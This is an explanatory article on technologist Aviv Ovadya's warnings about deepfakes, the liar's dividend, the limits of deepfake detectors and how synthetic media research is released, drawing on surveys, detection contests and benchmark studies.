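# Aviv Ovadya on deepfakes, synthetic media and the information ecosystem

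## Ovadya's warning and how fakes damage trust in real evidence

Aviv Ovadya is a technologist who works on how online platforms and artificial intelligence affect what people know and believe. He became known for warning before the 2016 US presidential election that the largest platforms were rewarding misinformation, and from early 2018 that software for fabricating audio and video would make the problem much worse. He called the outcome he feared an "infocalypse", or sometimes an "infopocalypse", which he defined in *What's Worse Than Fake News?* (Ovadya, 2018) as "a catastrophic failure of the marketplace of ideas".

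Ovadya uses three terms repeatedly in his writing on the subject. The information ecosystem is the people, organisations and systems that produce, distribute and consume news and other public information. Synthetic media is audio, video, images or text that software has generated or altered, usually with machine learning. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The first widely known deepfakes came from Reddit users who put celebrities' faces on pornographic actors. Writing for the Alliance for Securing Democracy in June 2019, Ovadya said that experts preferred the term "synthetic media" because the same technology could also, for example, produce realistic faces of people who do not exist.

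Ovadya took two degrees in computer science at MIT. He told the Brunswick Review that while there he accepted that technology might not be an unqualified good, since gains in efficiency often reduce a society's resilience. He then worked in Silicon Valley as a software engineer and product design consultant. He dropped that work in early 2016, after finding with an off-the-shelf analytics tool that a significant proportion of the most popular news on online platforms was inaccurate or misleading. A few weeks before that year's election, he presented his concerns to technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area under the title "Infocalypse". *He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis* (Warzel, 2018) reports that employees of the big platforms largely ignored the presentation, including a few from Facebook who later worked on cleaning up its news feed.

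People listened to Ovadya after the election. He became the founding chief technologist of the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility, where he led development of the Iffy Quotient, a measure of platform health, according to the center's *Aviv Ovadya* page. By 2019 he was running his own nonprofit, the Thoughtful Technology Project. A speaker biography at MIT Technology Review also lists fellowships at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism and at the Alliance for Securing Democracy.

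Ovadya's second warning, in 2018, drew much of its authority from his record in 2016. But in 2016 he was describing incentives that already existed and news that he had measured, while in 2018 he was projecting what people would do with tools that mostly did not work yet.

### The threat model of 2018

A forger with enough money or patience could always imitate a voice or doctor a film. Ovadya argued that machine learning would give the same ability to people with neither, and that this changed the problem. He told Warzel that "when anyone can do it because it's trivial", it becomes "a whole different ball game". Warzel's profile, which BuzzFeed News published in February 2018, describes three scenarios that follow from fakes becoming this easy to make.

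In diplomacy manipulation, someone fabricates an event to move a government to act. The profile's example is a fake clip of Donald Trump or Kim Jong Un declaring nuclear war, made by a model trained on hundreds of hours of real footage. In polity simulation, bots that write well enough to pass for constituents run a fake grassroots movement. Legislators and regulators can no longer tell which letters are real, so fake letters compete with voters' letters for their attention. Ovadya saw a crude precedent in 2017, when more than a million bot accounts flooded the US Federal Communications Commission's public comments on net neutrality. Automated laser phishing, a tactic that security researchers were already discussing, targets individuals. Software reads a person's public posts and writes them a message that seems to come from a friend, perhaps a message they have been expecting.

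Only diplomacy manipulation needs convincing audio or video. Polity simulation and laser phishing can run on text, and they do their damage by volume.

Ovadya said the forged declaration of war "doesn't have to be perfect", just good enough to provoke a reckless retaliation. If a leader has minutes to respond and forensic analysis takes hours, the forgery only has to fool people until somebody acts. Scientific American's introduction to an interview with the digital forensics researcher Hany Farid makes the same point about fakes in general, that the harm comes before the correction.

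The nuclear case may not be the best illustration. In *Deep Fakes*, the American legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2018) were less sure that a forgery would panic a well-equipped state into acting, because its intelligence agencies are well placed to judge a suspicious clip. They acknowledged that not every state has such agencies, but argued that a forger would usually do better to inflame public opinion until the government has few options left. A "good enough" fake then only has to convince a crowd, which is easier and more plausible than fooling a well-equipped state.

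Ovadya was also more careful about the technology than the word "infocalypse" suggests. In his June 2019 article, he called it a myth that people could already make a video of anyone doing anything. Face-swapping puts the target's face into an existing video, so the forger first needs footage of someone else performing the act, preferably someone with similar hair and build. Facial reenactment transfers an actor's expressions to the target, and at the time it generally required a static background and many trial runs. Neither method could make a scene from nothing, and he expected this limit to last for "at least the next few years". It lasted that long but has since disappeared. By March 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported, AI-made videos of missile strikes on Tel Aviv that never happened were circulating beside real footage of the war with Iran.

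### Believing lies and believing nothing

Ovadya's 2018 essay opens by asking which hurts civilisation more, "no one believing anything, or everyone believing lies". The harms differ because a correction might persuade a voter that a forged clip is fake, while a voter who has stopped believing any clips may hold no false beliefs but also rejects real evidence. Ovadya worried about general disbelief because representative government depends on accountability, and citizens cannot hold officials to account for things they have no way of knowing.

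Ovadya used an email inbox to explain how people might give up on telling true from false. If laser phishing made every piece of spam look like a message from someone the reader knew, finding the genuine messages would become harder as the fakes multiplied. Eventually it would take more effort than those messages were worth, and the reader would give up on the inbox, including messages from real friends. Ovadya thought a torrent of misinformation would lead people to treat the news the same way, and he called this "reality apathy". He noted that it was already common where information is poor and people assume it to be wrong. He was alarmed by the prospect of it in developed democracies, which need a minimum of attention from voters.

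This can happen without anyone believing a fake. In 2019 Ovadya described a second response, "reality sharding", in which people choose what to believe and form increasingly like-minded groups.

An early experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, then both at Loughborough University, supports the idea that deepfakes cause more doubt than deception, though less firmly than their summary implies. They used a deepfake that BuzzFeed had released in April 2018 as a public warning, in which a synthetic Barack Obama insults Donald Trump before the screen splits to reveal the actor Jordan Peele doing the voice. They described the experiment in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. They showed 2,005 people in the UK one of three versions: four seconds containing the insult, 26 seconds without the reveal, or the full video. They then asked whether Obama had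 ever called Trump by the offensive word used in the video.

The deceptive cuts fooled no more people than the full version did. Roughly 15 to 17 per cent of each group answered yes. But about 36 per cent of those who had not seen the reveal said they did not know, compared with 27.5 per cent of those who had. People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media, even after the researchers controlled for their earlier trust in it.

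The study's design limits what it can show. No group watched an ordinary video, so the gap of eight or nine points could mean that the deceptive cuts created doubt or that the reveal removed it. The researchers randomly assigned the videos but not the uncertainty, so the link between uncertainty and distrust is only a correlation. The estimated effect of the deceptive cuts on trust through uncertainty was also tiny, about 0.015 on a question with four possible answers. The insult was wildly out of character for Obama, which probably reduced the number of people who believed it.

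Lower trust alone does not show apathy, which is a matter of what people do. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues measured behaviour directly in a field experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. They showed a random group of readers how hard it is to tell AI-generated images from real ones. These readers became more concerned about misinformation, and their trust in news, including the *Süddeutsche* itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations (a small effect by the usual conventions). Yet their daily visits to the paper's digital content rose by 2.5 per cent in the immediate aftermath, and after five months subscriber retention was 1.1 per cent higher, which cut the cancellation rate by about a third.

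This is close to the opposite of the abandoned inbox. Campante and colleagues favour the explanation that a trustworthy source becomes more valuable as fakes multiply, even to readers who trust it a little less than before. Ovadya's inbox has no such source, since every message looks equally genuine and none comes with a reputation attached. Both results may therefore be right, but about different people. Readers of an established newspaper have a source to fall back on, and an experiment on them does not show how people without a news source they trust would react.

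### The liar's dividend

When people doubt recordings in general, a guilty person caught on a genuine one can plausibly claim it is fake. Chesney and Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. In their account, the claim only works on people who have heard of deepfakes, so the dividend grows as public education about deepfakes succeeds.

The idea slightly predates its name, and Ovadya is sometimes credited with a statement of it that was Renée DiResta's. In Warzel's profile, published five months before Chesney and Citron posted their article, DiResta, a researcher of computational propaganda, observed that nobody needs to make a fake video, because pointing out that the technology exists is enough to "impugn the integrity of the stuff that's real". Her example was Trump's denial that it was his voice on the *Access Hollywood* tape, the recording of lewd remarks that surfaced during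 his 2016 campaign. Bustle later combined her words with a remark of Ovadya's and attributed both to him.

Ovadya shared this concern. In MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019), he said that doubt about real media had been his biggest worry "from the very beginning". The 2018 profile and essay partly support this. The essay mentions general disbelief in its first sentence, but his examples are of fakes that someone believes or that overwhelm people with noise. His June 2019 article gives the example of a politician who disowns a damaging but authentic video. In a footnote to *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) wrote that the mere existence of the technology lets bad actors claim that evidence of corruption or war crimes is synthetic. They noted that allegations of fakery had helped to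 justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a cabinet minister in Malaysia.

The Gabon case is the better documented of the two. President Ali Bongo had been out of public view for months in late 2018. The government announced that he had suffered a stroke and released a video of his New Year's address. Many viewers thought he looked wrong and suspected a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup, citing the video as part of their motivation, and failed. Forensic analysis never found any manipulation. So real footage failed to settle a question, which is what Ovadya feared. But the doubters were the president's opponents and the public, not a guilty person trying to escape blame. The Malaysian allegation, which helped an accused man, is closer to what Chesney and Citron had in mind.

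Something similar happened to Benjamin Netanyahu in March 2026. Rumours spread online that an Iranian strike had killed the Israeli prime minister, and some users offered as proof a still frame in which he seemed to have six fingers, a familiar flaw in AI-generated images. He responded with a video of himself drinking coffee in a Jerusalem café and joking about his death. The Jerusalem Post reported that within hours people were going through the clip frame by frame and calling it AI-generated, citing the way the cup moved, a blur in the picture and an apparent shift in his teeth. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute described such claims as examples of the liar's dividend, but in this case people disbelieved a man who was telling the truth. *Deep Fakes* has no term for that. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of public reactions during the conflict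 in Sudan, uses "perceived AI deepfake" for cases where people reject something genuine because they suspect it is synthetic, and the term fits both the Bongo and Netanyahu cases.

In both episodes viewers reasoned from small oddities in the picture. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reported three studies in which distortions of a video, as well as the flaws deepfake software leaves behind, could make it less credible. If that holds outside the laboratory, witnesses who depend on authentic clips from cheap phones or heavily compressed uploads are at a disadvantage. Sam Gregory of Witness, a nonprofit that helps people document human rights abuses, told MIT Technology Review that activists in Brazil already feared that footage of a police killing would no longer be enough to start an investigation.

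Anecdotes cannot show how often people succeed in dismissing real evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the tactic in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each respondent read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The experiments used four politicians, two from each party, who were no longer in office. In four of the experiments, some respondents then saw no reply from the politician, while others saw a false claim that the story was fabricated. The claim either stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days or blamed political opponents.

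The lie worked against written reports. It raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when it stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 when it blamed opponents, which are roughly medium-sized effects for this kind of research. In the first study, about 44 per cent of those who read the report and saw no reply opposed the politician, and the false claims reduced that to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even supporters of the other party became less negative about the politician.

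The lie mostly failed against video, with no significant gain in three of the four tests. The exception came in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations even though respondents had watched the politician say the words. Schiff and colleagues offer several possible reasons. One is that people had learned about deepfakes, since the share of respondents who had never heard of them fell from 22 per cent in the first study to 8 per cent in this one. If Chesney and Citron are right, the lie should work better as awareness grows. But this study also ran just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different survey panel. One positive result in four does not settle the matter. All the interviews also took place before video generators were in general use, so the finding that the lie mostly fails against video comes from a public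 that had much less reason to doubt video than today's.

In the experiments, falsely claiming that something was fake did not lower respondents' trust in the media compared with saying nothing, in text or in video. A single false denial can benefit the liar without visibly eroding the information ecosystem. The survey tested only one exposure, so it cannot show whether hundreds of false denials would erode it.

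### The objection that deception is old

Ovadya told the Brunswick Review that when he began raising the alarm in 2016, people most often responded by asking him to prove that there was a problem. Two years later, he was still hearing that this had always been true and nothing was new. Some serious researchers have defended this objection. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, Paris and Donovan (2019) traced decades of audiovisual manipulation and concluded that deepfakes are no new threat to democracy. They coined "cheap fakes" for deceptions that need no advanced software, such as a clip played at the wrong speed. They argued that new media technologies reopen the argument over who has the expertise to interpret evidence, and so over who has power, but do not in themselves change how evidence works in society. The researcher Joshua Habgood-Coote, featured in Marketplace's *Should we worry about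 deepfakes and an “epistemic apocalypse”?* (2023), likewise questioned whether the catastrophic predictions were justified.

Ovadya told the Brunswick Review that saying nothing is new is like saying nuclear weapons are no problem because there was always war. A spear can also kill a person, he said, but nuclear weapons were new in scale and scope and forced a change in the whole of diplomacy. In his 2019 article, he disputed the claim that Photoshop had done no harm. In 2017, for example, someone doctored a photograph to show the American football player Michael Bennett burning a US flag, and fact-checkers around the world spend much of their time on simple edits of that kind. He argued that synthetic media would add tools that are easier to use, and that video and audio are often more persuasive than still images.

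The comparison shows that an old activity can become a new problem when its scale changes, so the long history of lying doesn't settle the question. But it doesn't show that synthetic media has changed the scale of deception by nearly as much, and some evidence supports the sceptics on this point. Schiff and colleagues found the clearest liar's dividend against written reports, which people could call lies long before machine learning. In one of their studies, with 2,996 respondents, claiming misinformation won a politician more support than apologising did, but not significantly more than a plain denial. As they acknowledge, this could mean that the dividend is no larger today than it was in the past. It could also mean that plain denials work better now that people know about fakes, and the study has no data from an earlier period to test this.

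A bomb also destroys a city whatever its inhabitants believe, whereas a fake's effect depends on how its audience responds. Audiences adapt, as the German newspaper readers did. Ovadya's analogy doesn't account for this adaptation, although his own 2018 proposals, which included monitoring the information ecosystem and verifying authentic footage, depended on it.

The comparison also fails on the question of control. States have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons partly because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce and hard to obtain. *Deep Fakes* contrasts this with synthetic media, where the main input is knowledge, which academics and companies have their own reasons to spread. Chesney and Citron concluded that the capacity to make deepfakes would spread rapidly despite any efforts to safeguard it.

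## Why detecting fakes is not enough

Ovadya did not expect software that detects forged video to be enough for long. In his 2018 essay, he wrote that "initially, forgery detection may work well enough", but he thought society might very soon need new technical infrastructure to prove that a camera had recorded a video at a particular time and place. The American think tank Brookings, in *Fighting deepfakes when detection fails*, likewise expected automated detection to help "for the next few years".

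Ovadya's fullest treatment of the subject is *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021), written with Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI and Sean McGregor of the XPRIZE Foundation and the company Syntiant. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, who contributed equally, argued that "as detection practices become more accessible, they become more easily circumvented". They developed the argument in three hour-long workshops with ten experts, who then had three weeks to comment. Three of the experts did research and development for global media organisations, three worked on products or policy at large technology companies, two were machine learning researchers, and two specialised in human rights and misinformation. The paper contains no new experiment and presents a considered expert judgement of the situation at the end of 2020.

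### What a detector looks for

In the paper, a detector is a tool that estimates whether a media file is synthetic by looking for traces, or artifacts, in it. These include teeth that disappear, lines that shift strangely across a face, and statistical oddities in the sound. Most detectors are neural networks, programs that learn to separate real from synthetic media from many labelled examples of both.

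Investigators can also expose a fake by finding the footage that the forger altered, showing that the politician was abroad that day, or comparing the clip with one from another angle. The paper sets these methods aside because most detection research concerned artifacts, and the dilemma it describes applies to artifacts in particular. A forger who learns which artifacts a detector detects can try to remove them, but can do little to change a politician's travel records.

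How much a forger can learn from a detector depends on how much its owner exposes it. Leibowicz and colleagues distinguish five levels of exposure, listed here from most to least.

| Exposure level | What an outsider has | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly shared trained model | The complete working detector | Any determined adversary can hide the traces it responds to |
| Open access queries | Near-unlimited verdicts on files of their choice | A determined adversary eventually gets a fake through |
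| Public untrained model | The published design, without what the network learned | Only people with expertise, data and computing power can rebuild it |
| Controlled access service | A limited number of verdicts, after vetting | Trusted partners can share results at little cost, unless someone leaks or steals an account |
| Private use | Nothing, perhaps not even knowledge that the detector exists | Circumvention is hardest, but the detector still misses kinds of fake it never learned |

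Even a private detector reveals information once its owner acts on the results. If a platform labels or removes a video immediately, the uploader learns that this file failed and can infer that others passed. The uploader learns less if the response is delayed, and nothing if the platform only counts fakes in aggregate. Explaining a verdict makes it more believable to the public, but also helps forgers. Leibowicz and colleagues concluded that each use of a detector makes it less likely to work in future, at least against adversaries who can do original research.

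They illustrated the risk of open access to detectors by calculating that an adversary facing one that is 99.9 per cent accurate will get a fake through after 1,000 tries on average. If the detector misses each fake with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one miss within 1,000 tries is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999^1000).

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, but they usually aren't. Versions of one fake share most of their traces, so a detector that catches the first may catch them all. But an adversary who learns from each verdict will need fewer tries than one who guesses. The figure of 1,000 is therefore an illustration, and the real number could be higher or lower. Even so, a high score on single files offers little protection against someone with unlimited attempts, which is why a cap on queries helps.

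Some fakes, like the forged declaration of war, only have to last until somebody acts. The paper uses six fictional characters to represent its adversaries and the people who unintentionally help them. One of them, "Bully Bob", is a teenager who fakes clips of his schoolmates and is content if the clips stay online for a few hours. Another, "Market-manipulator Mike", may only need to fool trading software for a fraction of a second.

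### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

The paper's evidence on accuracy comes from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest with $1 million in prizes that Facebook ran with partners from December 2019 to March 2020. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants submitted more than 35,000 models. Participants trained the models on over 100,000 clips of paid actors, some of whose faces Facebook had swapped. Facebook ranked the models on 10,000 clips that no entrant had seen.

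Leibowicz and colleagues reported that the contest entry that ranked first on Facebook's own data, with about 83 per cent accuracy, fell to 905th on user data, with 57 per cent. The winner was about 65 per cent accurate on user data, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

Calling the unseen clips "user data" is a little loose. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) explains that only half of them came from the internet, while the other half were new clips of the paid actors. If anything, including the actors made the detectors look better. On log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, the winner scored 0.20 on the actors' clips and 0.66 on the internet clips. Giving every video a 50 per cent chance of being fake would have scored 0.69. The best entries still ranked internet fakes above genuine clips more often than chance, so some of what they had learned carried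 over to the internet clips.

Nobody had made those internet clips to defeat the entries. Detectors therefore had two separate weaknesses: they generalised poorly to unfamiliar fakes, and an adversary could learn to beat them. The detection dilemma concerns the second weakness, and restricting access to detectors does not make them better at recognising unfamiliar fakes.

### False alarms when fakes are rare

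A platform that scans every video can also flag far more genuine videos than fakes when fakes are rare. Suppose it hosts one million videos, 100 of them synthetic, and its detector correctly classifies 65 per cent of both the synthetic and the genuine ones. It flags 65 of the fakes, but it also flags 35 per cent of the 999,900 genuine videos, or 349,965. Only about 0.02 per cent of the flags are correct.

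Even a much better detector, with 99 per cent accuracy, would flag mostly genuine videos. If 100 in every million videos were fake, it would flag 99 fakes and 9,999 genuine videos, so about 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. For at least half of them to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one genuine video in 10,000. The contest's organisers made the same point, suggesting that fakes might be rarer than one in a million.

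This argument is weaker where fakes are more common, and their proportion varies with the setting. If half the clips that reach a fact-checker are synthetic, the 99 per cent detector is right about 99 per cent of the clips it flags. Synthetic video is also much more common than it was in 2020. If one upload in ten were synthetic, about 92 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct. But a flag would then be weak evidence of deception, since much of the flagged video would be advertising, jokes and art.

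*Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes* (Kahn, 2020) reports a different defence of imperfect detectors from Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, who thought they could still deter less technically skilled people. Leibowicz and colleagues would largely agree, since they expected most of their precautions to work against amateurs but not against a state.

### Detector tests in 2025 and 2026

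Detectors have improved since the contest, but so have the fakes. The best evidence on media in circulation comes from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* by Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025). They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024, mostly through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine file. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Nine open-source detectors that had scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on their original test data scored between 0.43 and 0.63 on this collection.

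Commercial tools did better. The best were right on 78 per cent of videos, 82 per cent of images and 89 per cent of audio, though the audio figure is probably too high because the researchers had used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. They estimated that trained human analysts would be right at least 90 per cent of the time, based on how often their labellers agreed with each other, though labellers who agree can still be wrong. The collection was also harder than average to judge, since people tend to submit what they can't judge for themselves.

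Much of the gap seems to come from training data. When Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source detectors on part of the collection, the best reached 75 per cent on video and 86 per cent on audio, close to the commercial tools. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned one of the weak open-source methods better and got 81 per cent, almost level with the best commercial tool's 82. But retraining only prepares a detector for the kinds of fake already collected. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) used more than 500,000 newly generated images, and fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 0.6.

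In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used nine newer video generators to produce fake footage from the opening frames of real videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies. They also simulated what happens to a clip as people share it. Seven conventional detectors, with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on public reference data, averaged between 0.44 and 0.57 in these tests. A group of detectors built on large multimodal models caught 46 per cent of the fakes before simulated sharing and 1.4 per cent after it.

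In November, *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos that had gone through simulated reposting on social media. When limited to wrongly flagging 1 per cent of genuine videos, the best detector caught 14 per cent of the fakes. On the platform with a million videos, it would catch 14 fakes and raise roughly 10,000 false alarms.

Liu and colleagues also compared results before and after reposting. The detector that performed best at low false-alarm rates had an AUC of 0.93 on the original files but was close to chance after reposting, because compression had erased the fine traces it depended on. Another was almost unaffected by reposting, but its AUC never got much above 0.69 and it flagged nearly half of the genuine videos. Its false alarms rose by a further 39 percentage points on real footage with ordinary camera flaws, such as autofocus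 that keeps readjusting. So a witness with a cheap phone, whose footage viewers may already find less credible, can also have genuine video flagged as fake.

Both tests are limited because the researchers simulated the sharing. Liu and colleagues also tested only detectors with publicly available code, so their results don't show how well the best commercial products would do. However, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes that found a similar gap between test scores and performance in use. According to *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026), scores on the standard tests keep rising without a matching improvement on the deepfakes in circulation.

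### How near the contest is to its end

Leibowicz and colleagues expected the contest over artifacts to end when synthetic media became indistinguishable from unmodified video. At the end of 2020 they saw no sign that this had happened.

Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who builds detection tools, judged in January 2026 that ordinary people, and sometimes institutions, could no longer tell deepfakes from authentic recordings. Lyu (2026), in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, added that voice cloning had crossed an "indistinguishable threshold", with a few seconds of audio now enough for a convincing copy. Test results support his judgement on video. When Liu and colleagues asked 225 people to judge 22 clips, the participants were right 54.7 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 54.5 per cent they would have scored by calling every clip fake. The 13 specialists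 among them did no better than the students.

Whether software can detect a fake depends on the file. An original file from a current generator can still carry traces that the right detector picks up, as the AUC of 0.93 shows. After a few reposts, little of that advantage remains. Liu and colleagues doubt that artifact detection will work indefinitely even on original files, because a generator whose output matched real video in every respect would leave nothing to detect.

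Ovadya was therefore right that detection would become less effective, but by using the word "initially" he perhaps overstated how well it worked at first. Even early on, automated detection did not work well on what people actually shared. It scored 65 per cent in 2020, when the fakes were far cruder.

### Who should have the best detectors

Leibowicz and colleagues proposed "goldilocks exposure", a level of access between the openness that weakens a detector and the secrecy that keeps it from the people who need it. A small number of trusted organisations would share the strongest detectors and use them sparingly. Civil society hubs would offer weaker versions to vetted journalists and others, monitoring their access and capping their queries. A hub that vetted carelessly could lose its own access. Hubs would pass clips that looked capable of serious harm to better detectors. Leibowicz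 and colleagues also wanted outside funding for forensic services that could train newsrooms and supply them with tools.

They acknowledged that the scheme has drawbacks. If developers share too little, fewer people will work on detection and most defenders will fall behind the generators. Vetting also creates gatekeepers. Above all, the scheme could leave journalists and activists in poorer countries with little access, because those countries have fewer organisations able to vet and train them. The authors noted that some would prefer this inequality to widely available detectors that don't work, but they urged the field to aim for equal access. They left open who should get access, what kind of access they should get, and who should decide.

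Many security researchers would reject the scheme's premise. The paper gives their view to a character called "Researcher Roberta", who publishes ways to defeat detectors because she believes that exposing flaws is the best way to strengthen systems. The paper responds that fraud prevention has often relied on a period of obscurity, and that researchers sometimes publish a flaw that nobody can fix. The second point seems to be the crux, because publishing a flaw helps defenders if they can fix it before others exploit it, and some flaws in detectors may be impossible to fix.

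But openness has produced results. Facebook had three universities probe the winning models for weaknesses before it helped the winners release their code. Castaneda and colleagues could nearly match the best commercial tool because the method they improved was public. Researchers have also adopted compromises close to what the paper recommended. Chandra and colleagues share their collection only with people who verifiably work on detection or at research institutions, and Liu and colleagues keep their answer key on a server that returns only overall scores.

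The warning about poorer countries has proved accurate. Staff at Witness, the human rights nonprofit, describe a "detection equity gap" between what detectors can do technically and how well they work where people most need them. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak found that secrecy was only part of the cause. Fact-checkers also face subscription fees, unreliable internet connections and tools that require programming skills. Giving everyone access to detectors would not close the gap, because many were trained mainly on English or Spanish speech and white faces. Experts struggled to verify a recording from Sudan, for example, because their tool could not process the local language.

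Free public detection tools have also done harm. Online detectors flagged a genuine video of Phyo Min Thein, the former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar, as fake. In Mexico, journalists ran a photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors and got conflicting results, with one detector labeling the original as manipulated. Experts with better tools then established which image was fake.

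### What detectors still do for investigators

Those experts belonged to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which Witness set up to connect journalists and fact-checkers with forensic specialists. It is close to the kind of hub Leibowicz and colleagues had in mind. Its record shows why someone can be sceptical of automated detection without rejecting detectors, which the 2021 paper describes as one useful tool among several.

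Detectors work best on clear footage of one person talking to the camera without background noise, such as a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president that the force analysed. They matter most for leaked phone calls and other audio, where an investigator has no picture to search for or location to check. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes an Indonesian case in which a tool analysed a poor recording of a minister supposedly berating his staff, and specialists who knew the typical features of synthetic audio could confirm its result.

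The specialists also catch the tools' mistakes. In Georgia, a detector found signs of AI in a video used as evidence in a case against protesters. The experts explained that the signs came from edits: someone had blurred parts of the picture and drawn a red circle to point something out. But experts can't recover detail lost in a bad copy, and the quality of a video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine was too poor for the tools to analyse.

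Detectors are weakest at showing that genuine footage is genuine, the task that matters most for Ovadya's larger worry. If a detector finds no artifacts, the file may be real, or the detector may have missed them. The force confirmed that a speech by a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana was authentic after he had dismissed it as a deepfake, but its experts found it hard to produce evidence for that conclusion.

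*What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) recounts a case from the United States in July 2026 that shows the same asymmetry. A fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread online until tools identified it by an invisible watermark from the generator. A few days later, his office released a real photograph to end the speculation. Some detectors found no trace of AI in it and others reported a low probability that it was AI-generated, but none could prove that it was genuine.

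## Controls on synthetic media tools and proof of origin

Watermarks, like the one that exposed the fake McConnell photograph, are signals that a tool places in synthetic media so that others can recognise it later. They are one of several precautions that Ovadya wanted people to take before a fake circulates, either when developers release a tool or when someone makes a recording or an image. In his 2018 essay, he called for ways to authenticate genuine media. His 2019 paper with Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge, on the release of research, also listed some precautions for toolmakers, which he later developed in an article of his own.

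### How research turns into misuse

Ovadya and Whittlestone used voice cloning as their running example because it had good uses in translation and audio editing as well as obvious criminal ones. They distinguished three hazards by whom each helps. Finished software that clones any voice is a product hazard, since a prankster with no technical skill can use it. Published code, training data or a trained model is a data hazard, which helps people who can program but have no access to researchers. The idea that a cloned voice would improve a phone scam is an attention hazard, because it may reach criminals who hadn't thought of it.

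Reducing one hazard can make another worse. If researchers keep quiet about voice-cloning scams, criminals get fewer ideas, but telephone companies may also see no reason to stop callers from faking their numbers. Ovadya's own warnings carried an attention hazard because they too could give criminals ideas. Columbia Journalism Review cited the paper in discussing how reporters should cover DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, and suggested that they might need to delay stories and link sparingly.

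A capability does lasting damage only after passing through three stages: awareness, deployment and sustained use. A scammer first has to learn that voice cloning exists, and perhaps persuade a boss that it is worth paying for. To deploy it, the gang needs someone who can run the software and get round any consent check, though a gang that already runs phone scams can add a cloned voice without changing its strategy. In the United States it was also easy to make a call seem to come from a relative's number. Sustained use depends on whether the new scam makes money and whether the gang can tell that it does.

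A lack of misuse so far does not show that a technique is safe, although some researchers argue that it does. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy product, so the lack of abuse was little guide to what would happen once somebody did. The method for making synthetic faces, by contrast, was more than a year old when websites began to offer the faces to anyone. People who ran fake accounts could then immediately use pictures that no reverse image search would trace.

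Once a capability is easy to use and has proved profitable, society can rarely take it back. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this the access ratchet. They concluded that people should ask early how close a technique is to becoming easy to use and profitable.

### Options for releasing research

Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted to move beyond a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing, so they offered a range of options. They wrote that they were "not arguing for any specific approach", and the paper does not argue for secrecy.

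| Choice | Options | How it might apply to voice cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A running system, source code, training data, a trained model, or only a paper | Publish the method but keep the trained model |
| Timing | At once, on a set date, after periodic reviews, after an outside event, or in stages of increasing power | Wait until telephone companies can block faked numbers |
| Audience | Anyone, approved applicants, people who have passed an audit, or a trusted research community | Share the model with groups that build voice detectors |

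In his 2018 essay, Ovadya proposed "societal impact review boards", inside companies or independent of them, modelled on the boards that judge whether medical studies are ethical. He argued that no established group of experts had both the motive and the resources to assess what new AI systems would do to society. In their 2019 paper, Ovadya and Whittlestone described how medical boards exempt studies with minimal risk, review slightly riskier ones quickly and reserve full scrutiny for the rest, and can later suspend a study they approved. They suggested that funders might pay for similar expert reviews, so that the work wouldn't fall on individual researchers. They thought better procedures might even make research more open, since some organisations were already withholding results on their own judgement.

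They also recorded serious objections. A laboratory that withholds its work may lose ground to one that doesn't. Restriction can concentrate power in the few groups that keep the best models. If the incentives to build something are strong and the barriers are low, withholding it may be futile. Deciding what to withhold is also difficult, because two papers that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination.

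They replied that release practices could still reduce harm even if they only slowed the spread of a technology, because delay gives people time to build defences. Speaking for himself, Ovadya went further and suggested to Agarwal, in *Deepfakes for Good*, that developers should limit public access to deepfake tools until researchers had completed some protective "fortifications".

### What open-weight generators did to the case for delay

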